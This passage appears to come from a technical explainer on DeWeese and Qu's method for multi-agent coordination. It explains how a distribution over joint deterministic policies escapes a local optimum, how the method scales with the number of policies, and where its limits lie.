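Following each policy for longer doesn't solve the coordination problem by itself. In the two-action coordination game, (b, b) remains a local optimum for every $k$ if the agents sample their policies independently. DeWeese and Qu's method avoids this local optimum because its distribution over joint policies can move probability directly from (b, b) to (a, a), as a central controller can. After training, the team draws one deterministic joint policy, and each agent can carry out its part separately.

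The distribution must assign a probability to every deterministic joint policy. Two agents, each with two actions and ten possible observations, have 1,048,576 such policies. Ten agents, each with five actions and three possible observations, have about $9\times10^{20}$. The number of updates need not grow this quickly, because in mirror descent with an entropy-based distance and a uniform start, the starting distance is the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 48 in the second example. But an exact update still requires a $k$-step value for every policy. As $k$ grows, the method comes closer to evaluating every joint policy in full and choosing the best.

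DeWeese and Qu suggest estimating these values from simulated play and representing the distribution with a diffusion model. They leave larger simulations and learning without a known model to future work, and their theorems assume exact gradients. Sampling would not make the worst case easier, because the lower bound for finding one rewarded joint action among millions still applies.
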